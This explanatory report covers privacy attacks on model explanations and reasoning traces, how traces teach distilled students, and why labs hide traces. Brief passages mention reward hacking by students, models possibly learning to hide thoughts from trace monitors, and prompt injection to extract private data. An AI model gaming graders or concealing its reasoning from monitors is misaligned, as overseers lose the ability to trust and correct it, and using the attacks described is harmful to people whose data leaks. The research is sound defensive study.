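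They tested both versions on neural networks, each trained on up to 5,000 records, with three ways of generating counterfactuals. On census and diabetes data, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51, barely better than guessing. On the HELOC home equity data, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The best result came from the careful version with C-CHVAE, the method that generates realistic applicants. That combination found 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

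The test's usefulness depends on how many people the attacker checks. Suppose an attacker tests all 100,000 adults in a region, and 5,000 of them are in the training data. The test would flag about 257 members and 950 non-members, so nearly four out of five flags would be wrong. An attacker who tested only a short list of likely customers would be right much more often.

The C-CHVAE result also reversed the original idea, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that networks of this kind tend to generate examples that resemble their training data. An attacker would have to know in advance whether a short or a long distance indicates membership. On the same data set, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals helped Dissanayake and Dutta's copier least, so a lender that chose this method to protect its model might expose its customers more.

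The distance was much more informative when the data had many features. On artificial data, the careful version sometimes identified members better than attacks based on the model's error, even though those attacks had more access to the model. The real data sets had fewer than 50 features each. Oksuz and colleagues also cite an experiment on brain recordings by Ezzeddine's group, where adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. This is one of the larger measured gains from an explanation, but it comes from a single data set.

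### Reconstructing the input

To reconstruct a record that someone else submitted, the attacker first submits their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations. They then need the explanation of the victim's record, which the victim may have shared online or someone may have stolen from the company's files.

*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), by Luo and colleagues, applies this to Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. In the loan example, an attacker who enters an income of 50 gets an income score of 2, and one who enters 60 gets 4, so the score rises by 0.2 for every thousand pounds. If a stolen report gives a score of −2, the attacker can work out that the applicant's income was 30 without knowing the weights or the average applicant's income.

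The prediction alone reveals much less. A 4.7% chance of approval fits an income of 30 with debts of 10, an income of 45 with debts of 20, or an income of 15 with no debts. Shapley values distinguish these cases because they give one number for each feature.

Real models are rarely this simple, and services usually estimate Shapley values by random sampling, which adds error. Luo and colleagues still report accurate reconstruction of important features after about 100 queries. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo's team demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. Features that mattered more to the model were easier to recover. A feature the model ignores always scores zero, so an attacker can't infer its value from its score.

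*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), by Zhao and colleagues, uses saliency maps to reconstruct input images. One possible target is a service that recognizes emotions from faces. The label "happy" fits millions of faces, but the map also shows roughly where the eyes and mouth are. The attacker trains a network to turn predictions and maps back into images, using a separate image collection and access to the service.

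Reconstructions were better with maps than with predictions alone, and better still with several maps of the same image, one for each possible label. Even when the service offers no explanations, an attacker can improve on predictions alone by training a substitute model to estimate the maps. Image similarity scores are an imperfect measure of the harm. Oksuz and colleagues note that a blurry face may still be recognizable, while a high score may come mostly from the background.

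Removing a sensitive feature from the model's inputs may not protect it either. In experiments by Duddu and Boutet, also covered in the review, attackers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had not been given either, because other features were correlated with them. Attacks using only explanations worked better than attacks using only predictions, and combining the two did not reliably improve the results.

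Differential privacy during training does not prevent any of these reconstructions, because the victim's record may never have been in the training data. The more direct remedy is to treat explanation reports as personal data and limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them.

### Private data in a language model's conversations

A language model's training data is the text its developer used to set the weights. Conversation data is everything the model receives during use, such as messages, uploaded documents and records it looks up. An attacker can recover training data only to the extent that the weights retain it, but the model reads conversation data directly and can copy it word for word into its reasoning trace.

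*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models acting as personal assistants with access to a user's private details, both by questioning them directly and by giving them tasks to carry out as agents. The models' reasoning traces often contained sensitive details. For instance, a model deciding whether to share a phone number may write the number in its trace. Longer reasoning made the final answers more cautious but put more private data into the traces.

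Such details can reach other people if the model accidentally repeats part of its trace in the answer, or if an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads to make it reveal the details, a technique called prompt injection.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends the work to confidential records about third parties. The tests covered four families of models with a reasoning mode. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the trace but not in the answer.

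The results for Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, show why the choice of baseline matters. With reasoning turned off, 55% of its answers leaked protected information. Turning reasoning on reduced this to 42%, so the model would seem safer to someone who saw only the answers. But 65% of replies now leaked something in the answer, the trace or both. That is 23 percentage points higher than the rate for answers alone with reasoning on, but only 10 points higher than the rate with reasoning off.

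Leak rates varied widely among other models. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked anything in its answers, but its reasoning traces exposed protected records in 50% of replies. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 did so in 16% and 3%. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in traces. Most models also reasoned in English and sometimes translated records from German, French or Italian, so a filter that searches for the original wording could miss them.

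An attacker who can read the trace needs very little prior knowledge, since the trace may state the private detail outright. The risk depends mainly on who can read the trace. If an assistant holds only the user's own data and shows the trace only to that user, the trace reveals little that the user doesn't already know. A customer service assistant that can look up other customers' records is more dangerous. Hiding the trace removes the most direct way to get private data, but outsiders have recovered credentials and personal data from encrypted reasoning blocks that people had published.

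### Training data in reasoning traces

There is much less evidence that traces expose training data. In the most direct test, *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from books and scientific papers to continue, and examined whether the traces read more like remembering or guessing. The attacker must already have the passage, so this method can be used to infer whether it was in the training data (membership inference) but not to recover unknown text.

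Hu and colleagues used software that turns each trace into a list of numbers representing its meaning, because counting words of hesitation such as "hmm" and "wait" gave unreliable results. They took one reference point from traces about famous proverbs, which models have memorized, and another from traces about vague invented phrases. A passage scored higher the closer its trace was to the proverb reference point.

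Across QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, the attack using reasoning traces averaged 72% accuracy on 6,112 passages from 184 books and 65% on 1,605 passages from 55 papers, where guessing would give 50%. The best earlier attack without traces averaged 54% on book passages and 57% on paper passages. Combining all the passages from a book raised accuracy to 92%, compared with 74% for the best attack without traces.

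Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for Claude Sonnet 4 by also applying their own method to the answers alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the method identified 12% of the member passages from books using the answers and 22% using the traces. For papers, it identified 9% using the answers and 19% using the traces. Adding the answers to the traces did not consistently improve the results.

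Shortening the traces helped hide which passages were in the training data. In a test on 200 book passages, another model condensed Claude's traces to a few sentences. The share of training passages identified at the same 5% error rate fell from 33% to 5%, no better than guessing, though the AUC fell only slightly. Summaries still leaked some information in the main experiment. GPT-5 mini returned only a summary of its reasoning, and the attack correctly classified 68% of book passages and 57% of paper passages.

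All these figures could overstate how much the traces reveal about training data. The non-members were all published after May 2025, while the members were older works that earlier researchers had used. The traces might differ because the model had trained on reviews of and quotations from a famous book, or because a recent passage mentions recent events, even if the model had never trained on either book itself. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm exactly what the commercial models had trained on. A cleaner test would use a model with published training data and compare members and non-members that are equally old and well known.

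## Why does a reasoning trace teach more than an answer?

A student fine-tuned only on a teacher's answers gets no examples of how to reach them. Reasoning traces supply those examples, and experiments since 2025 show that a fairly small number of them can greatly improve a student's problem-solving.

### What the student learns to predict

Supervised fine-tuning tries to minimize a quantity called the loss, which Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write as a sum over tokens. For a question q and a target text with tokens r₁ to r_T, it is

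loss = −[ln P(r₁ | q) + ln P(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + ln P(r_T | q, r₁, …, r_(T−1))]

Each P is the probability the student assigns to the correct next token, given the question and the target's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 100%, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 1%. The total loss is the sum of the losses on all the examples.

Take the vector problem from earlier, which asks for the k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. If the target is only "−1/3", the sum has about four terms. If the target is a trace of typical length for DeepSeek-R1, it has about 6,000. The terms also ask for different things:

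| Target | Text the student already has | Text it learns to write next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The question | −1/3 |
| Trace | The question | A plan: work out both vectors, then set them proportional |
| Trace | ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b = (10, −4) | −4(k − 3) = 10(2k + 2) |
| Trace | −4k + 12 = 20k + 20 | k = −1/3 |
| Trace | k = −1/3 | A check: ka + b = (−10/3, 4/3), which is −1/3 times (10, −4) |

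A student trained on the answer alone can reduce its loss by memorizing that this question goes with −1/3, which is useless for any other pair of vectors. Each line of the trace follows from earlier ones by a rule, such as cross-multiplying, that also works on other problems.

Traces also let the student model do more computation. A model does a limited amount of computation per token. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that a model can therefore solve only problems of limited complexity if it doesn't write out its reasoning. A student trained on traces learns to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, whereas one trained on bare answers learns to reply immediately. The order of steps in a trace matters for the same reason. People can easily follow a text that gives each conclusion before the working, but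 a student model has trouble learning from it because it has to produce the conclusion before doing the work.

Finally, the wrong turns in a trace give the student examples of noticing an error and going back, which a polished solution lacks.

### The first students

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect on a large scale in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce most of about 800,000 training examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples, left after DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this data, without any reinforcement learning.

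The table shows their scores on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an exam for strong US high school students), GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). GPT-4o is an OpenAI model without a reasoning mode.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 29% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 56% | 49% | 38% |
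| Llama student, 8 billion | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 70% | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 50% | 33% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47% on AIME, 26 points below the model of the same size trained on R1's traces.

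In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model could improve with far less data. They collected 59,029 questions and generated a reasoning trace for each with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They then dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and tended to have long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

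| Test | Before | After training on 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27% | 50% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 84% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49% | 57% |

Gemini scored 60% on AIME. The student reached 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The student's score of 27% before training is also a rough starting point for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, since DeepSeek did not publish equivalent scores for its students.

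The choice of questions seemed to matter more than the number. Training on 1,000 random questions gave an AIME score of 37%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53%. But the test had only 30 problems, so these comparisons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full set and the chosen 1,000 ran from the full set being 13 points worse to it being 20 points better.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so few examples are enough because the student had already seen a lot of reasoning in its original training data, and fine-tuning only activates the ability. Li, Cao and colleagues found some support for this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained the same student on 17,000 traces from R1 and raised its AIME score from 17% to 57%. (The starting score they measured was three problems out of 30 lower than the one Muennighoff's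 group measured.) Updating fewer than 5% of the weights worked about as well as updating all of them, which would be surprising if the student had to learn a lot of new knowledge.

### Traces and answers on the same questions

Neither DeepSeek nor Muennighoff's group trained a matching student on answers alone, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the traces. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in 2026. They trained students on the same 10,000 questions, using either R1's answers alone or its answers and full traces. The answers could include a short worked solution.

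| Student | Test | No training | Answers only | Answers and traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 71% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | JEEBench | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LiveCodeBench | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42% | 44% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JEEBench | 17% | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveCodeBench | 13% | 10% | 10% |

The traces were clearly better than the answers in every case but the last. However, some of the gap exists because training on answers made the student worse. On MATH-500, training on traces raised the Qwen student's score by only one point, while training on answers lowered it by ten. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimized the model for that test.

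Ma and colleagues trained students on an even sparser target, the final answer with no working. Their teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight Qwen student, and their own three students had between one and three billion weights. On school word problems (GSM8K), the students scored 4%, 5% and 6% after training on bare answers, and 30%, 58% and 75% after training on traces. On harder problems, they scored 7%, 7% and 10% with answers, and 8%, 15% and 44% with traces. The paper did not report the students' scores before training, when some could probably solve many of the school problems. Training on bare answers may have made them stop writing out their work. The traces were at most 1,024 tokens long for the school problems and 2,048 for the harder ones, so even fairly short traces can help a lot.

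Reasoning traces don't always teach a student model more than answers alone. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compared the two on questions that require combining several facts, and found that which worked better depended on which of two benchmarks was used. A detailed derivation can be in a form that is hard for the student to learn. Rewriting the traces to suit the student gave better results than either the original traces or answers alone on both benchmarks, for four student models.

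*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) found that reusable "skills" drawn from an agent's work without reasoning recovered between 55% and more than 100% of reasoning's advantage. Adding reasoning traces to the source material helped on some tasks and hurt on others. But the researchers gave these skills to an existing model instead of training its weights, and produced each skill only once, so this is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

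### Which parts of a trace matter

Li and colleagues damaged traces to see which parts the student model needed. They started with 4,618 correct traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. Each copy's score is its average over four math tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
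| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" considered for removal and removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other problems | 52.0% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the worked solution | 49.5% |

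(Li and colleagues print 56.7% for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Wrong numbers in the reasoning traces did little harm until every digit was random, but steps that didn't follow from each other removed most or all of the benefit. A student trained on shuffled steps learned the words used in checking but not when to use them. It began more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

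The last row also compares full traces with worked solutions. The solutions were correct and came from the same teacher, yet training on them alone left the student worse than before. Training on short human-style solutions from a public collection also lowered its scores. On AIME, the student trained on the human-style solutions wrote about 700 tokens per problem and scored 13%, while the one trained on full traces wrote about 16,000 and scored 40%. Some of the benefit of traces therefore comes from teaching the student to work longer.

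The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content", slightly overstates the finding. A trace with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of correct steps, and the result with all digits replaced shows that content matters once it is damaged enough. One AIME problem also changes the average by almost a point, so the differences among the mildly damaged versions could be chance. Still, Muennighoff and colleagues' results also support the claim. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, and they kept the wrong ones on purpose.

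According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), developers may train on incomplete traces, cutting off those that exceed a limit of typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. If a student model can learn from traces with missing endings and wrong numbers, someone who can't see a teacher's trace may be able to train a student on an invented one, as long as its steps fit together. Researchers have tested this by reconstructing hidden traces.

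### The limits of imitation

Before reasoning models, there was a strong case that distillation produced only superficial copies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of responses from the best of these models as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often wrong.

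Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting with a larger model did. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had absorbed far more knowledge in its original training than a tiny set of conversations could pass on. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. When they trained a student on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling one factual question-answering test, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

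The later results largely fit this account. Qwen2.5-32B was a much stronger starting model than any that Gudibande's group used, and the traces concentrated on math, science and code. This narrower kind of imitation generalized surprisingly well. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with their tests, so their student had learned something it could apply to new problems. Copying the form of a derivation can help a student find an answer it was never given, even though copying the form of a factual answer doesn't supply the fact.

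Traces are still a poor way to pass on knowledge to a small model. DeepSeek's smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by 20 points but trailed it by 16 on GPQA, which depends more on knowing science. None of the six students matched R1 on any of the three tests in the table above. Going from 7 to 14 billion weights added 14 points to the Qwen student's AIME score, but going from 14 to 32 billion added only three.

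The student's existing ability also matters. Li and colleagues gave untrained models several attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After training on 17,000 traces, a student's single attempt was about as good as 2 to 16 attempts by its untrained version. This suggests the traces mainly made students more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than 10% of one set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and barely improved with training. But a Llama student of the same size scored 50% on AIME after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so a large enough set of traces can probably do more than make existing skills more reliable.

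Training on traces can also improve a student on the sampled tasks while making it worse at others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the Llama student got better at math and worse at coding, possibly because the traces had a style suited to math. Li and colleagues' student kept most of its general knowledge after training on R1's traces, but its score on school math in several languages fell from 42% to 34%.

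### The teacher as grader

A copier can also use a teacher without imitating its text, by having it score the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it generated 16 attempts per question and compared each attempt's score r with the others:

advantage = (r − mean score) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, according to their advantages. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question, whereas a teacher's trace would still show it a solution. DeepSeek's early efforts to improve two smaller models by reinforcement learning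 alone failed on AIME.

A simple program can score most math and coding problems, so a teacher is more useful where no such check exists. While selecting training examples, DeepSeek had another of its models, V3, judge whether some answers were correct by comparing them with a reference. To score general helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of responses, four times per pair and in random order, and used 66,000 of these comparisons to train a separate scoring model. Hiding a commercial model's reasoning trace would not stop an outsider from asking it for the same kinds of judgment. Muennighoff and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort questions by subject and to grade the Qwen models' attempts at them, which helped the team choose difficult ones.

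*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a model can reliably grade short answers by comparing them with a reference, but does this less reliably for long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. A student can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes instead of improving, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with its helpfulness scores and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

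Grading also takes more requests than collecting traces. With one request per attempt, grading 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions takes 160,000 requests, while collecting one trace per question takes 10,000. Each grade may be only a word long, however, so the cost depends mostly on how much text the grader reads.

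## Which labs hide their models' reasoning, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI withhold their current models' reasoning traces and offer summaries instead, while DeepSeek returns its traces in full. OpenAI has hidden its traces since its first reasoning model, but Anthropic, Google and xAI showed theirs for part of 2025. Preventing copying is one of several reasons for hiding traces, and the companies' documents mention it less often than outside accounts suggest.

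### How practice changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included reasoning traces for several sample problems, but users would see only a model-written summary. Developers who paid for API access did not get even the summary, according to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

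By contrast, DeepSeek released R1's weights on January 20, 2025 under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, and allowed customers to train other models on its API's output (DeepSeek, 2025). In its API guide, DeepSeek told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" R1's reasoning traces. Training a student model on those traces is therefore not adversarial distillation, because DeepSeek permits it.

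Five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and showed its raw trace. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gave three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between the trace and the answer that might indicate deception, and the traces were interesting to read. Anthropic called the visible trace a "research preview" and left open whether later models would have one. xAI also showed traces that spring. Box, which offers other companies' models to its customers, lists raw traces as accessible for Grok 3 Mini, released in April 2025.

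Google and Anthropic both changed their policies on showing reasoning in May 2025. Google had already removed raw traces from its API, but developers could still read them in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. At its I/O conference, Google replaced these traces with summaries, as an employee confirmed in *Massive Regression*, a thread started by users on its developer forum. Google also made the summaries available to API customers, who had been getting no reasoning.

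Anthropic's change was smaller at first. With the Claude 4 models, it used a smaller model to condense long traces, about 5% of cases according to its *Introducing Claude 4*. Users still saw the rest in full, and customers who needed every raw trace could ask the sales team. In January 2026, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace through Amazon's cloud service, but customers who wanted full traces from Claude 4 models had to contact their account team.

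Anthropic has since shown less of its models' reasoning. Its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines. Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, returned no reasoning text by default, and customers had to request the summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. All of Anthropic's newest models now have the same default.

xAI moved to summaries too. Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* describes them for a coding model that xAI released in August 2025, and xAI's *Reasoning*, updated in November 2026, describes them for the newer Grok 4.7.

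### What each developer shows now

The table shows what reasoning customers can see through each company's API as of late 2026. The last row covers Qwen3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to software for running such models, describes how Qwen3 writes its trace in plain text before the answer.

| Developer | What the customer can see | Who writes the summary | Charge for hidden tokens? |
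|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, otherwise nothing | A "summarizer" that OpenAI does not identify | Yes, at the output rate |
| Anthropic | A summary on request, otherwise nothing (newest models) | A different model from the one answering | Yes, at the output rate |
| Google | A summary on request, otherwise nothing | Not stated | Yes |
| xAI | A summary (Grok 4.7) | Not stated | Yes |
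| DeepSeek | The full trace | No summary | No hidden tokens |
| Alibaba (Qwen3, on the user's own machines) | The full trace | No summary | No hidden tokens |

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot hide the model's reasoning traces from the people who run it, because their own computers generate the text. A provider can hide traces only if the model runs on its servers.

A summary can be anything from a bare plan to a short worked solution. In xAI's sample, the summary for a problem about a projectile contains the whole calculation, from the energy equation to a final speed of about 42.4 meters per second. Anthropic's sample, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, lists every division. The GPT-5.4 mini summary of the vector problem described earlier contained no arithmetic. Companies choose the samples in their documentation, so these may not be typical.

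Anthropic also restricts other ways of seeing the reasoning. Several of its current models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". During long tasks, its newest models can write short notes for the person watching about what they just found and what they will do next. The customer receives a summary of these notes as well.

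### Protection against copying

OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning trace but did not explain the phrase. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

OpenAI's current documentation supports his reading. Its API discards an encrypted reasoning block if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model, or a different organization or user. OpenAI calls this rule "one of our safeguards against distillation". OpenAI is explaining how it handles encrypted blocks, not why it hides traces, but a company that guards the encrypted copy against distillation would have little reason to publish a readable one.

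The evidence about the other companies' motives is weaker. Anthropic writes that summaries preserve the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse. It did not include copying among the three downsides it listed when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace. A Google employee wrote in *Massive Regression* that product teams sometimes "have to weigh a lot of pros and cons", but did not name them. xAI's guide describes the encryption without giving a reason for it.

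Outside researchers often present it as settled that labs hide reasoning traces to prevent copying, but for Anthropic, Google and xAI this is an inference from what they do. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai et al., 2026) says that many providers hide traces because they are valuable for transferring capabilities, and cites 2026 reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of attempts to copy their models. All three companies had already started hiding or summarizing traces by May 2025. They may have known of earlier attempts, and the motive is plausible because models learn well from traces.

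### User experience

OpenAI also listed "user experience" as a reason in 2024, again without explanation. Anthropic gave more detail when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace. It had not applied its usual character training to the trace, so the text was more detached than Claude's answers. The trace also contained wrong, misleading and half-finished thoughts. Anthropic expected many users to find this useful and others to find it frustrating.

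Traces from some newer models are even harder to read. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a post about traces that researchers had recovered from several companies' models, Willison (2026) quotes GPT-5.5 working on a web page in fragments such as "Need maybe not need." He concludes that this text wasn't meant for people to read. That is a good reason to offer a summary, but a provider could offer the trace alongside it.

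Google presented its summaries partly as an improvement. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on AI Studio and the Gemini API, said they were meant to help API developers see what the model was doing at scale, according to TechIssuesToday. The summaries were an improvement for API customers, who had been getting none of the model's reasoning, but that does not explain why AI Studio users had to lose the raw traces.

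Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is speed. The answer starts to arrive sooner because the server sends no reasoning text before it.

### Harmful and private content

OpenAI wrote that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought" directly visible to users. Its point was that a model trained to give acceptable answers may still write unacceptable things while reasoning. For example, a model might list dangerous details while working out why it should refuse a request.

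Anthropic initially handled this problem by hiding only part of the trace. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning touched on topics such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons in a potentially harmful way, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was unavailable. The model could still use the encrypted reasoning, which it might need to give a harmless answer. Anthropic expected to encrypt reasoning rarely. Its API still has a separate block type for reasoning redacted for safety.

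This approach depends on the provider catching the harmful passages. It also doesn't address a second risk that Anthropic raised, that attackers could study the trace to design better jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Even a trace with no harmful passages can help them, because it may show how the model decided whether to refuse. Hiding the whole trace addresses both problems.

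None of these announcements and guides mentions protecting private data in the traces as a reason for hiding them, although Green and colleagues' results would support that reason.

### Freedom from pressure to look good

OpenAI's most detailed argument for hiding traces in 2024 was based on monitoring. The company thought it might later want to check traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user, which works only if the model can write its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. Without that training, a trace may contain objectionable text, which OpenAI did not want to show customers.

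Asimov's Addendum describes the same argument in terms of incentives. A company that publishes its traces has a reason to clean them up during training, and the model could then learn to leave bad thoughts out of the trace while still acting on them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still lists trace monitoring among the company's safeguards.

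Anthropic raised a related concern, which it called much more speculative. A model that learned during training that its reasoning would be displayed might start to reason less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. OpenAI attributed the pressure to its own training choices, but the effect Anthropic described could arise even if nobody trained the trace to look good.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a counterexample to part of OpenAI's argument. Anthropic published a trace that had not been through its character training, and accepted that some users would dislike it. So a company can show a trace without polishing it first, at least for a while. Hiding the trace removes one reason to train it, but doesn't guarantee that the company won't, since developers can train a hidden trace just as easily.

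### Customers' objections

The loudest complaints followed Google's change in AI Studio. Developers had used the traces to find where a model went wrong. One wrote in *Massive Regression* that the trace let them spot and correct the model's misunderstandings, and also see flaws in their own material that the final answer omitted. With only a summary, the developer wrote, they would have to guess whether the model had understood them. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* described the visible trace as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3.

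Google's staff largely agreed with the criticism. One employee acknowledged in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions. According to TechIssuesToday, Kilpatrick wrote of the raw traces that "the value is clear". Another reply in *Massive Regression* said raw traces could become a critical requirement as models took on more complex tasks. Google promised better summaries and earlier notice of changes but did not restore the traces. It now advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary.

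A second complaint is that customers pay for text they cannot read. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 hidden tokens to produce a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, 91% of them hidden. At Claude Opus 4's launch price of $75 per million output tokens, the reasoning would cost 22.5 cents and the answer 2.25 cents. One Gemini customer reported in *Question about requesting thoughts in response* that reasoning made up about 70% of their charges.

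An OpenAI customer can pay for reasoning tokens and receive no readable output if the model reaches the customer's token limit while still reasoning. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a request, and it recommends that new customers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer.

Google justifies charging for the full reasoning trace on the grounds that the model has to generate it to produce the summary. That is reasonable, since the computation costs the same whether or not anyone reads the trace. But customers who see only the summary have trouble judging whether the reasoning was worth buying. A developer quoted by TechIssuesToday said the trace showed when thousands of extra tokens were still moving the task forward and when they were useless. The APIs report how many reasoning tokens a request used, but customers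 have no text to check that number against.

Even the summaries are not always available. OpenAI may require organizations to verify themselves before they can get summaries from its latest models, which it says is meant to ensure safe deployment. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that o3 often failed to return summaries they had requested. One respondent acknowledged the omissions and said a full fix was on the way, but another developer later reported the same problem with GPT-5.2.

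The third complaint is that hidden reasoning leaves gaps in records. A company that lets an AI agent change its software may later need to establish why the agent made a particular change. Patrick McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for this in the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He found an encrypted string of 600 characters instead of the reasoning he expected. He could record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, but not the reasoning that led to those actions. He warned that developers should know this before promising anyone an audit trail. By his account, Anthropic's documentation at the time offered full traces only under an enterprise agreement.

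A full trace would be a better record than a summary, but still imperfect. When Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in their reasoning, so an auditor with the full trace could still miss the real cause of a decision. A summary adds another possible source of error, because a second model writes it and leaves things out.

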